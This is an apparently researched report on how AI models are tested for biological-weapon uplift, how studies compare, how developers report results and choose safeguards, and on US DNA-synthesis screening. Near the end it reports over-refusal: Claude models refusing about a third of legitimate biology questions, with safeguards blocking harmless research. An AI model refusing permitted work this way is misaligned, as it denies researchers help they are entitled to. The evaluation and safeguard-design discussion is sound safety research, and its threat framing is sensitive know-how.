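| First | 28% | 20% | 8 points | No previous model | 8 points |
| Second | 36% | 27% | 9 points | 8 points | 16 points |
| Third | 44% | 35% | 9 points | 8 points | 24 points |

No model reaches the 10-point threshold when the developer compares it with its predecessor or with the search tools available at the time. But people with the third model pass more than twice as often as people without AI. If the developer had compared each model with the fixed baseline, it would have had to add safeguards for the second model.

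Developers compare new models with their predecessors. *BioTIER* reports that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 on biological risk, and thought that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed 4.7. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a high or critical level without any clear jump, and recommend that evaluators also consider absolute risk.

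*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that several open-weight models performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b on the test of tacit knowledge, and that the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's expert reference. On this test, gpt-oss-120b added little to what other open-weight models could already do, but the models as a group were already close to the experts.

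A small change in the total score can also hide a larger change on the tasks that matter. On a benchmark of 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, two models might both solve every easy task, while the older model solves 4 hard tasks and the newer one solves 10. The total score would rise only from 84% to 90%, but success on the hard tasks would rise from 20% to 50%. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern like this across generations of models. Many tasks no longer distinguished the models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

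A defender of measuring marginal risk can reply that the earlier models already exist, so holding back the third model in the table would prevent only the last 8 points. This reply is good if the second model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it, but much weaker if the second model is closed, because its developer can still strengthen the safeguards or withdraw it. The appropriate baseline for a release decision is therefore what attackers would have if the developer held the new model back. To judge how much AI has added to the risk overall, testers need a baseline without AI.

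OpenAI's policy uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's uses the AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines avoid the problem of small steps, but they are difficult to recreate in a trial because participants have learned from years of using chatbots and many websites now contain text written by AI. One practical solution is to use three groups: one with the new model, one with an older model that stays the same in every trial, and one with web search but no AI tools. With groups of equal size, this requires 50% more participants than a trial with two groups.

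## How far results can be compared across studies

People compare studies to learn whether newer models are more dangerous than older ones, or whether one company's model is riskier than another's. Such a comparison works only if the studies made similar choices about the attacker, the task and the other parts of the test. The table shows all seven choices for nine studies, two of which need an introduction. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which people planned attacks with and without an unreleased model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives scores for 18 models on the same sets of questions.

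| Study | Threat model | Task | Performed by | Version | Baseline | Scoring | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Non-state groups, from a cult to a private military company | Full attack plan | Teams of three researchers | Two unnamed models, safeguards on | Internet | Judges, 1 to 9 | Statistical significance |
| OpenAI, 2024 | People seeking information on five stages of an attack | Five written questions | 50 biologists and 50 students | GPT-4, without refusals for the biologists only | Internet | Specialists, out of 10 | Significance after correction |
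| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | People with basic technical training | Plan for acquiring a weapon | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Safeguards removed | Internet | Rubric | Five times the baseline score |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Lone attacker with $7,500 | Full attack plan | 139 people with a little college biology | Unnamed, unreleased model | Internet | Experts, on several scales | Significant gain of at least 10% of the scale |
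| Active Site, 2026 | Novice producing a virus | Laboratory work with harmless materials | 153 novices | Several models, no classifiers | Internet | Success at all three core tasks | Statistical significance |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Novices | Written questions and coding | 57 people | Several models, safeguards on | Internet | Accuracy | None for risk |
| SecureBio, VCT, 2025 | No particular attacker | Virology troubleshooting questions | Model alone | o3, among others | Virologists | Every option right | Experts' average as a reference |
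| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Four kinds of attacker, from novices to large research groups | Question sets | Model alone | 18 named models | Published expert scores | Accuracy and refusal rate | An early-warning "yellow line" |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Machine learning expert with millions of dollars | Question sets | Model alone, with a browser | Modified open-weight model | Helpful-only o3, other open models, experts | Accuracy | OpenAI's High level |

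No two of these studies made all seven choices the same way. The baseline varies least, since six of the nine compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. The thresholds differ far more. Only Anthropic and Amazon specified how large an improvement would matter, and their rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose people score 25% without a model and 60% with it, in a trial large enough for the difference to be statistically significant. The gain of 35 points is more than three times Amazon's minimum, but the ratio of 2.4 is less than half of Anthropic's threshold.

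*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that comparisons would mean more if testers described the assumed attacker in greater detail. That would help, but some developers use the same tests for very different attackers. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* uses one set of biological tests to assess the risk from people of low or moderate skill who want a medium-impact weapon and from highly skilled people who want a high-impact one, so a score has to be interpreted separately for each group.

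### RAND's exercise and Amazon's trial

Amazon's trial had the same basic design as RAND's. The 139 participants in the biological part had each passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. All received the same agent, target and budget, and planned the remaining steps. Forty-nine used the model from the start, and 90 worked without it. Half of those 90 then revised their plans with the model on a second day, which let Amazon measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. The experts did not know who had used the model. Amazon found no material uplift in biology but did find some for radiological weapons.

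Neither study found a clear improvement in biological attack plans over what people managed with the internet alone. Amazon's result is stronger evidence, because RAND compared only 12 teams and could reliably detect only a very large effect. With groups of 49 and 90, Amazon could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation on a single measure (2.8 × √(1/49 + 1/90) ≈ 0.5), although correcting for its many measures raises that figure.

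Comparing effect sizes requires a common scale. RAND scored from 1 to 9, so Amazon's minimum effect of 10% of the range equals 0.8 points on RAND's scale. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of RAND's models ran from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so RAND's data are consistent with an effect that just reaches that minimum. The conversion is rough because RAND combined the biological and operational scores into one figure, while Amazon tested each measure separately.

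Even with corrections, we can't tell whether Amazon's model helped people more than RAND's models from 2023 did. RAND's participants had seven weeks, and one of their models often refused to help, while Amazon's participants planned for a day or two in a single scenario. If one study had found a larger effect, nobody could tell whether the model or the conditions had caused it. Neither study names its models, so outsiders can't retest them under matching conditions.

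Amazon's own data also seem to show a danger by one criterion and none by another. Experts rated the model's biology instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of cases, nearly twice the 10% threshold Amazon had chosen, but a developer that reported only uplift would seem to have found no danger.

Second-hand summaries also introduce errors. In their survey of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues write that RAND tested GPT-4, although RAND did not name its models. They also write that OpenAI's 2024 assessment had no control group, although half of its participants worked without GPT-4.

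### Two scores on ProtocolQA

Shanghai AI Laboratory and OpenAI both used ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench that tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. Shanghai AI Laboratory kept the multiple-choice format, on which experts average 79%. OpenAI rewrote the questions to require written answers. McCaslin and colleagues say it did this to make the test harder and more realistic. OpenAI's expert reference score in the gpt-oss-120b study was 54%.

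DeepSeek's R1 scored 76.9% in Shanghai's test. It is valid to say that R1 scored below the experts' average in that test and that the modified gpt-oss-120b scored below the expert reference in OpenAI's. But Shanghai's published scores are consistent with a set of 108 questions, so R1 fell short by only about two questions, which is well within chance.

The multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. A simple correction for a test with *k* options is

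(score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Shanghai AI Laboratory's published sample question has five options. If every question does, correcting for blind guessing lowers R1's score to about 71% and the experts' to about 74%. The correction doesn't account for the help a model gets from seeing answers it would not have produced on its own.

These figures don't show whether R1 would beat OpenAI's expert, because the 54% comes from a better-than-average expert on a harder format, while the 79% is an average on an easier one. To link the two tests, someone would have to give both to the same models, and ideally to the same people.

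### Audits of what developers publish

Readers can correct for differences between studies only if developers describe their tests. In June 2025, Epoch AI examined the model cards of eight developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had reported biological tests. As far as Epoch AI knew, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI had released no information about whether they had run any. Epoch AI used a lenient standard, counting a developer as having reported tests if it gave at least one or two lines on its methods and results.

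The four developers that did report varied widely in the tests they described. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI considered Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's of Llama 4 less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. OpenAI's biological section for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those for its previous releases.

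Epoch AI considers benchmarks the only tests whose results readers can easily compare numerically across companies and over time. Google DeepMind relied on benchmarks most heavily, for about 80% of its tests, so by this measure its results were the easiest to compare. But that share gives every test equal weight, and two of the three most common benchmarks had largely saturated, so a reader could compare many of the scores without learning much about the risk.

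Results from private tests are much harder to compare. Epoch AI considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could know how o4-mini would do in Anthropic's planning trial. Even the trial's fivefold threshold was unclear, because the internet-only group averaged 25%, five times that is 125%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

Epoch AI listed four developers that had published no tests as of June 2025. Any of them may have published some since, though Paskov and colleagues still found large gaps in the testing of open-weight models in 2026.

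In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked three reports against the STREAM standard in much finer detail. They chose the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. All three predated STREAM, so the companies had not been trying to meet it. Two analysts independently assessed most of the benchmarks, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could object before publication.

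Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to one benchmark. Of those 23, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. No report gave a sample question from a benchmark, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

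The figure of 16 makes the industry look better than it is, because it combines the best parts of different reports. The table shows how many criteria each report at least partly met on individual benchmarks.

| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, written answers | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long written questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, its best result | 11 of 23 |
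| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and WMDP, its best results | 5 of 19 |

All three reports included a version of VCT, but only Google DeepMind's gave confidence intervals, and only Anthropic's and OpenAI's gave a human baseline. No single report therefore had all the information a reader would need to judge both whether one model had really outscored another and how the two compared with people.

Reed and colleagues tried to fill one of these gaps by adding experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro then appeared to beat the experts on three tests and plausibly match them on three more. But they acknowledge in the caption that the VCT experts took the harder multiple-response version of the test, while Gemini took the single-answer version. The same mismatch of formats hid o3's improvement over o1 in OpenAI's report.

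The audit covers only benchmarks in three reports from one spring, and it acknowledges that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. It recommends further audits of later models, but nobody appears to have published one. It also describes a general impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Openness and information hazards

Developers withhold details partly because of information hazards and partly to keep test questions out of training data. The Frontier Model Forum also worries about attention hazards, meaning that a report could give someone the idea of misusing AI in this way. Some of the most sensitive information is also necessary for comparing studies. A full account of how testers elicited a model's capabilities would show whether two testers had made the same effort, but it would also show an attacker how to get more out of the model.

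In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers publish as much as possible. If a detail is too sensitive, they recommend that the developer share it with a third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement about it in the report. If developers followed STREAM, readers could tell whether two benchmark scores came from the same format, version and baseline, but they would have to trust the third party about the withheld details and could not use them to adjust a score. STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a poor test with a thorough description can meet every criterion. The first version does not cover expert probing or uplift studies.

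Gupta and colleagues propose common criteria for uplift studies. Testers would set a minimum and maximum education for participants, specify the steps of the attack, and decide in advance how much improvement would be material. Trials that shared all these settings would be comparable. But each tester may choose which steps to cover, if they state their choice, so two trials could both follow the framework and still cover different attacks.

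The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who should receive it. An asterisk marks information that may move to another tier depending on the test results.

| Tier | Recipients | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, general methods, participants' background, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, full methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations |
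| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, ways in which testers enhanced the model\* |
| 3 | The developer and others who need the information to reduce the risk, such as government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private question sets |

If every developer followed these tiers, the public could usually learn who took part, which model they used and what the baseline group scored, but usually not the full threat model or the details of elicitation. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted testers to publish elicitation methods, though they did not reach a consensus. The tiers conflict with STREAM, which asks for elicitation details in the public report unless they are too sensitive. The Forum's members are AI developers and have commercial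 as well as safety reasons for keeping such methods private.

Withholding details could also bias what the public sees. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. When a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is sensible for each report on its own, but outsiders would get far less detail about alarming results than about reassuring ones, and the models of most concern would be the hardest to compare.

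AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the independence and access of outside evaluators. It does not require them to use the same tests, so following it doesn't make their scores comparable. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, discloses whether it received funding for an assessment and never accepts funding that depends on the result. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio also reports whether redactions materially affect its conclusions and whether it had enough access to the model. This information helps readers decide how far to trust two assessments and whether the evaluators worked under similar conditions.

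Secure sharing could make results from private tests comparable. If Anthropic shared its planning trial with OpenAI through a private system like the one Pannu and colleagues suggested, both companies could run it with the same rubric. A government institute could also run it on both companies' models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* supports sharing sensitive results with developers and trusted governments, and giving the public a description of the test and perhaps some invented examples.

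Sharing the questions creates a risk that developers will train on them or on similar ones. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that only holding back a large proportion of the questions can reduce this risk substantially, and suggests that impartial bodies keep the withheld questions. The public would also have to rely on whatever summary the institutions chose to publish.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, proposes that a panel examine restricted evidence and publish a statement on whether it supports a developer's claim. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 2,400 private prompts and claims that it stays below a danger threshold. The panel finds the claim adequately supported, with three minor gaps. Such a statement would give readers a reason to believe the claim, but they could not compare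 the model with one that another developer had tested on different prompts.

### Evaluators that test many models

An outside evaluator can avoid many of these problems by running the same test on several models under the same conditions. Epoch AI gives two examples. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from major developers in May 2024, and RAND's analyses covered more than 30. In two of these cases the evaluators did not name the models. Results for unnamed models can show how widely models differ, but readers cannot match them with the developers' own reports or follow a particular model over time.

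The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2024, NIST published an assessment that names the model tested, OpenAI's o1. Reed and colleagues cite it as an example of a developer sharing details with a government body. A series of such reports would allow comparison only if the evaluators kept the tests the same or ran old and new models side by side. CAISI has also produced a template for evaluation reports, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The template could make different evaluators' reports easier to compare.

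SecureBio names the models it assesses, which include GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and can run the same private tests on different companies' models. It publishes its own report alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores so that they can't target particular questions. It also withholds some tasks from everyone and regularly compares scores on these with scores on the rest. A model that did much better on the shared tasks would probably have learned them in training.

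These precautions make SecureBio's results more comparable than most, but outsiders can't repeat a private test. Developers also decide whether to give SecureBio early access to their models. A developer that declines will be missing from the comparison, and its models may be the ones outsiders most need to know about.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report is unusually open. It names all 18 models and runs them all on published tests with the same software. The models include several from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, three of the four developers for which Epoch AI had found no published biological tests. The table gives a selection of the results. BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA both test whether models can find errors in laboratory procedures, but in BioLP-Bench the models write their answers and another model marks them.

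| Model | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 79.0% | 38.4% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.9% | 20.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 73.2% | 30.3% | 87.1% |
| o4-mini | 64.8% | 45.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with extended reasoning | 63.0% | 18.9% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 14.7% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 2.3% | 71.6% |

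ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test much the same skill, but which model looks more capable, and whether a model seems to have overtaken human experts, depends on which test is used. R1 did best on ProtocolQA but scored less than half as much as o4-mini on BioLP-Bench. The experts fell behind o4-mini on BioLP-Bench but beat it by 14 points on ProtocolQA. Every model beat the expert reference score on WMDP, but that score came from only two experts working without outside resources.

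Testing models under identical conditions does not show every model's full ability. Four of the LAB-Bench sections were designed for models with tools, but Shanghai AI Laboratory ran them without any and advises caution about the results. On 33 difficult cloning tasks, the largest version of Llama 3.1 scored 12.1% and the smallest 33.3%. The larger model is unlikely to know less biology, so the settings, the answer format or chance probably explains the gap. Extended reasoning also changed refusal rates, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 67.9% to 95.6% on one set of dangerous requests and lowering Qwen 3 32B's from 31.8% to 19.0%. A comparison of the two companies' safeguards would therefore differ greatly depending on whether the tester had turned on extended reasoning.

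The laboratory's safety score for hazardous biological knowledge is less useful than the separate results it combines. The score is the average of a model's error rates on two knowledge tests and its refusal rates on two sets of dangerous requests. Llama 3.1 8B scores about 0.64 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, about 0.53. The small Llama model scores higher largely because it knows less. It is also open-weight, so users can remove its refusals, but the score gives them the same weight as a closed model's.

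Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had reached its yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and it wanted detailed threat modelling before making any firmer claim. It also describes automated benchmarks as a stand-in for trials with people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the assessment with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The update covered five areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and persuasion, but not biology, so the laboratory's biological comparison still stops at models from mid-2025.

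## From test results to safeguards

Developers have to decide whether to add safeguards even when their test results are inconclusive, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's were. Several large developers have faced this since 2025, and their decisions depended as much on how they treat uncertainty as on the test scores.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Developers cannot tell whether many current models are dangerous. The models score too well on written tests for developers to rule out a danger, and the trials that could confirm one are slow to organise and can end without a clear answer, as Active Site's did. A developer that requires proof of safety before leaving out safeguards will therefore add them to all of these models.

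A calculation with invented figures shows the appeal of asking for proof of safety. Suppose safeguards cost a company $50 million a year, an attack would cause $100 billion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent half of the attacks the model would otherwise make possible. The safeguards are worth the money if the yearly chance of such an attack without them is above 0.1%, because 0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion is $50 million. A trial with a few hundred volunteers cannot show that the chance is below 0.1%.

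The share of attacks the safeguards prevent matters just as much. If they would stop only one attack in a hundred, because they are designed for the wrong kind of attacker, the yearly chance of an attack would have to exceed 5% to justify the same spending.

### What developers decided

| Developer and model | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A small planning trial, expert red-teaming and virology tasks, none of which settled the question | Released with ASL-3 protections because the company could not rule the danger out |
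| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | No definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Results at the company's alert threshold | Judged to be below the critical capability level |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 (2026) | For Mythos 5, significant help to well-resourced attackers if the model had no safeguards | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached |

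Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards in 2025 without having shown that their models were dangerous. OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Google DeepMind handles the same uncertainty differently, by setting an alert threshold below its critical level. This gives it some warning before a model meets its definition of dangerous. The companies may have used different rules for doubtful cases, so a difference in their labels doesn't necessarily mean that Google's models have less biological knowledge than OpenAI's.

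Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 depended heavily on the wording of its CB-2 threshold. In its June 2026 system card, the company said the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. On the same evidence, the model might have crossed the version used before May 2026, which also covered help to teams that already had expert support.

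Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not make protein design and other research biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model. Anthropic mentioned this restriction in August, when it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The restriction limits some of what the skilled users described in CB-2 could do, although Anthropic had not declared that threshold crossed.

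The most recent decision on record is OpenAI's High rating for its new biology model in October 2026.

### Precaution and its critics

In announcing its strategy *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND (2026) argues for precaution, warning that some safeguards will take years to build, test and put in place, and that waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap. The strategy's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which she sees as a reason to act now. A developer can also relax a safeguard that proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo an attack or recall an open-weight model.

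Critics object that the tests do not demonstrate a danger. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, still counts laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental validation among the barriers to misuse. Some also argue that few people want to carry out a biological attack. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to the publication Transformer. Yet it notes that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest use of a bioweapon in the country's modern history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use them.

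The rarity of attacks is good evidence that most people capable of one are harmless, but it is less reassuring if a technology would make many more people capable. At 10,000 a year, American universities have awarded about 250,000 relevant doctorates in 25 years. Suppose one in 250,000 people with the ability to attempt a serious attack does so. If a model gave that ability to ten million more people with the same inclinations, 40 of them would attempt an attack. The trials so far give little reason to think that a model can give ten million people this ability, so the dispute is still about how much models help.

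A more practical objection is that "we cannot rule it out" may always be true. As models improve, the rule will apply to every new release and no longer distinguish worrying models from ordinary ones. Developers could address this by stating what evidence would lead them to remove a safeguard, but none of the reports that Reed and colleagues audited did so.

Uncertain evidence can justify a filter that rarely affects legitimate users and that the developer can switch off later, but it is much weaker support for denying scientists access to a useful tool indefinitely.

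### Matching safeguards to threats

The Frontier Model Forum's brief sets out a preliminary taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse, and the Forum stresses that society also needs protections outside the models. The right safeguard depends on who the attacker is and what they still need.

| Assumed threat | Relevant test | Safeguard | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice with a public chatbot | Uplift trial with novices | Refusals and output filters | To withhold dangerous instructions from the general public |
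| A skilled person or team | Expert probing and agent tasks | Vetted access | To reserve advanced abilities for users whose identity and work the developer has checked |
| Someone who modifies an open-weight model | Tests of a modified version | Data filtering | To keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start |
| Someone who needs genetic material | Acquisition plans and tests involving DNA orders | DNA-synthesis screening | To stop dangerous orders and identify the buyer |

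Refusals and output filters, which check an answer before the user sees it, are suited to stopping novices, who usually can't fill in what the model leaves out.

A skilled attacker may ask the same technical questions as an ordinary researcher, in which case a developer can tell little about the purpose from the question and has to rely more on who is asking. With vetted access, a developer can give a vaccine researcher more help than it gives an anonymous user. Guerra proposes similar tiers of access for biological data, so that legitimate scientists can use the datasets most relevant to misuse. She told Axios that pharmaceutical companies already restrict much of their data, and that she worries more about open tools and data from universities and research institutes.

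Refusals and vetted access do little for an open-weight model because, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes, no company oversees its use. Developers can instead filter hazardous material out of the data before training the model. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists information removal as a priority. Tests of filtering should give the model a web browser, because it may be able to look up what the developer left out. Filtering also has a drawback for science, since the developer cannot restore the missing knowledge for a trusted virologist without training the model further.

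DNA-synthesis screening guards against an attack at a later stage. Companies that make DNA to order check the requested sequence and the customer before they start production. These checks work the same whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a scientific paper or a colleague.

### When the test and the safeguard address different threats

Suppose a developer finds that its model helps novices answer virology questions, and responds by refusing such questions from everyone. Professional virologists then lose the tool too, although the test provided no evidence about them. Another developer might find that its model can operate protein-design software for a trained biologist, and add a filter that blocks obvious requests for weapons. The filter may protect the public from novices, but the developer was worried about the model's help for trained users.

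Some tests cannot show whether a safeguard would work because they leave out the step it protects. Nobody in Active Site's trial had to order DNA, so the trial could not measure how much screening would slow an attacker down. *ABC-Bench* does include a screening task. A high score on it gives DNA suppliers a reason to improve their screening and developers a reason to restrict their models, but the suppliers may never see the result.

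Broad safeguards block many harmless questions because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. If a model receives a million legitimate biology questions in a month and 100 from attackers, a filter that stops 90% of the attackers' questions and 5% of the others will block 90 dangerous questions and 50,000 harmless ones. If vetted users send 80% of the legitimate questions and can skip the filter, it will block only 10,000 harmless questions and still block 90 dangerous ones, provided the vetting admits no attackers.

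### Measuring safeguards and usefulness together

A refusal rate alone does not show whether a safeguard distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) proposes measuring a safeguard's effect on both kinds of request and identifying which part of the system produces that effect.

A question to a biology assistant can go through two stages. The model may refuse it. If the model drafts an answer, a separate controller can allow the draft, add a warning, remove part of it or refuse to deliver it. Mahato counts everything except allowing the draft as an intervention, then compares pairs or small groups of questions on the same topic, some risky and some harmless:

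Selectivity = intervention rate on risky questions − intervention rate on harmless questions

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 risky questions and 20 of 100 harmless ones, which gives a selectivity of 40 points. A controller then blocks half of the remaining questions of each kind. The system now blocks 80 risky and 60 harmless questions, so selectivity falls to 20 points. A tester who looked only at the risky questions would see 20 more blocked and miss that the system had become worse at telling the two kinds apart.

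Mahato tested six combinations of models and controllers. To pass, a combination had to intervene more often on risky questions than on harmless ones, and its intervention rate on ordinary research questions had to be below 20%, even at the upper limit of the statistical uncertainty. Two combinations passed, both using Claude Opus. The model's own refusals produced a selectivity of 55.3 points, while the controllers lowered it by 4.3 points in one combination and did not change it in the other. Reporting only the final result would have made the controllers look effective.

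The two successful combinations performed worse on 104 new pairs of questions. They still intervened more often on the risky versions, but the upper limits on their intervention rates for the harmless versions were 51.8% and 40.9%, far above the permitted 20%. On a separate set of legitimate biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. A controller that runs after the model cannot reverse those refusals, so no such controller could have brought either Claude model within the limit.

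These figures probably overstate the burden in one respect, because a warning counts as an intervention even though the researcher still gets the answer. The study also includes no attacker. It relies on existing labels for which questions a model should refuse, and those labels reflect someone else's judgement about the threat. Mahato tried to check automatically how much information remained in the edited answers, but none of the automated graders was reliable enough. Mahato therefore does not claim that the safeguards reduced biological risk.

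### RAND's nine measures

RAND's strategy assumes that no single safeguard will stop every attacker, and combines nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of products and customers to cover more of the biological materials an attacker would need.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, better methods of identifying who was responsible, and a rapid response to outbreaks.
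- Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

RAND matches these measures to different attackers. Cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone individual with little money or expertise. A well-funded group or a state is more likely to get around such barriers, so RAND puts more weight on raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught. Public health preparedness also acts as a deterrent in this plan, because an attacker has less to gain if the target can contain the outbreak quickly.

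In an interview with RAND (2026), Guerra confirmed that the strategy covers disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count. She compared this with the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million. She also said AI could contribute by helping people overcome the obstacles to getting a biological weapon, bypass controls on materials, or design agents that don't exist in nature.

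These assumptions favour measures against diseases that spread. Early warning and rapid response could save most of the potential victims of a pandemic, but could do much less for people exposed to a toxin in a single building. Such an attack could still kill thousands, which would be "severe" under OpenAI's definition, though far below the scale that RAND planned for.

Layers of safeguards are most effective when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each stop half of all attackers, independently of one another, one attacker in eight gets past all three (0.5³ = 12.5%). If all three stop the same half, the other half get through. This is a good reason to combine measures as different as monitoring chatbots and screening DNA orders. RAND criticizes today's safeguards as fragmented and says they were not designed to work together. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says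 that AI developers need the government to share information about threats, and that the government needs access to advanced commercial models.

### The US rules on ordering synthetic DNA

In April 2024 the White House issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under President Biden's executive order on AI, presenting it as a way to manage AI risks in synthetic biology. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the framework made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on buying from suppliers that follow it. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

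The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

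The main advance over the 2024 framework, which relied largely on suppliers' own assurances, is that NIST will verify screening by red-teaming both the screening systems and the suppliers. Violators can lose funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress.

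The policy depends on two assumptions, that an attacker would need synthetic DNA and that federal funding gives the government enough leverage over the market. The second does not fit the attackers in many AI tests well. A novice working alone is unlikely to have a federal research grant, and NTI notes that the rules do not cover individuals, companies or laboratories with private funding. Suppliers that also serve federally funded laboratories may screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. Kevin Esvelt hopes they will, because this would make it harder for skilled people working alone to get dangerous sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen and screening is only one of many defences.

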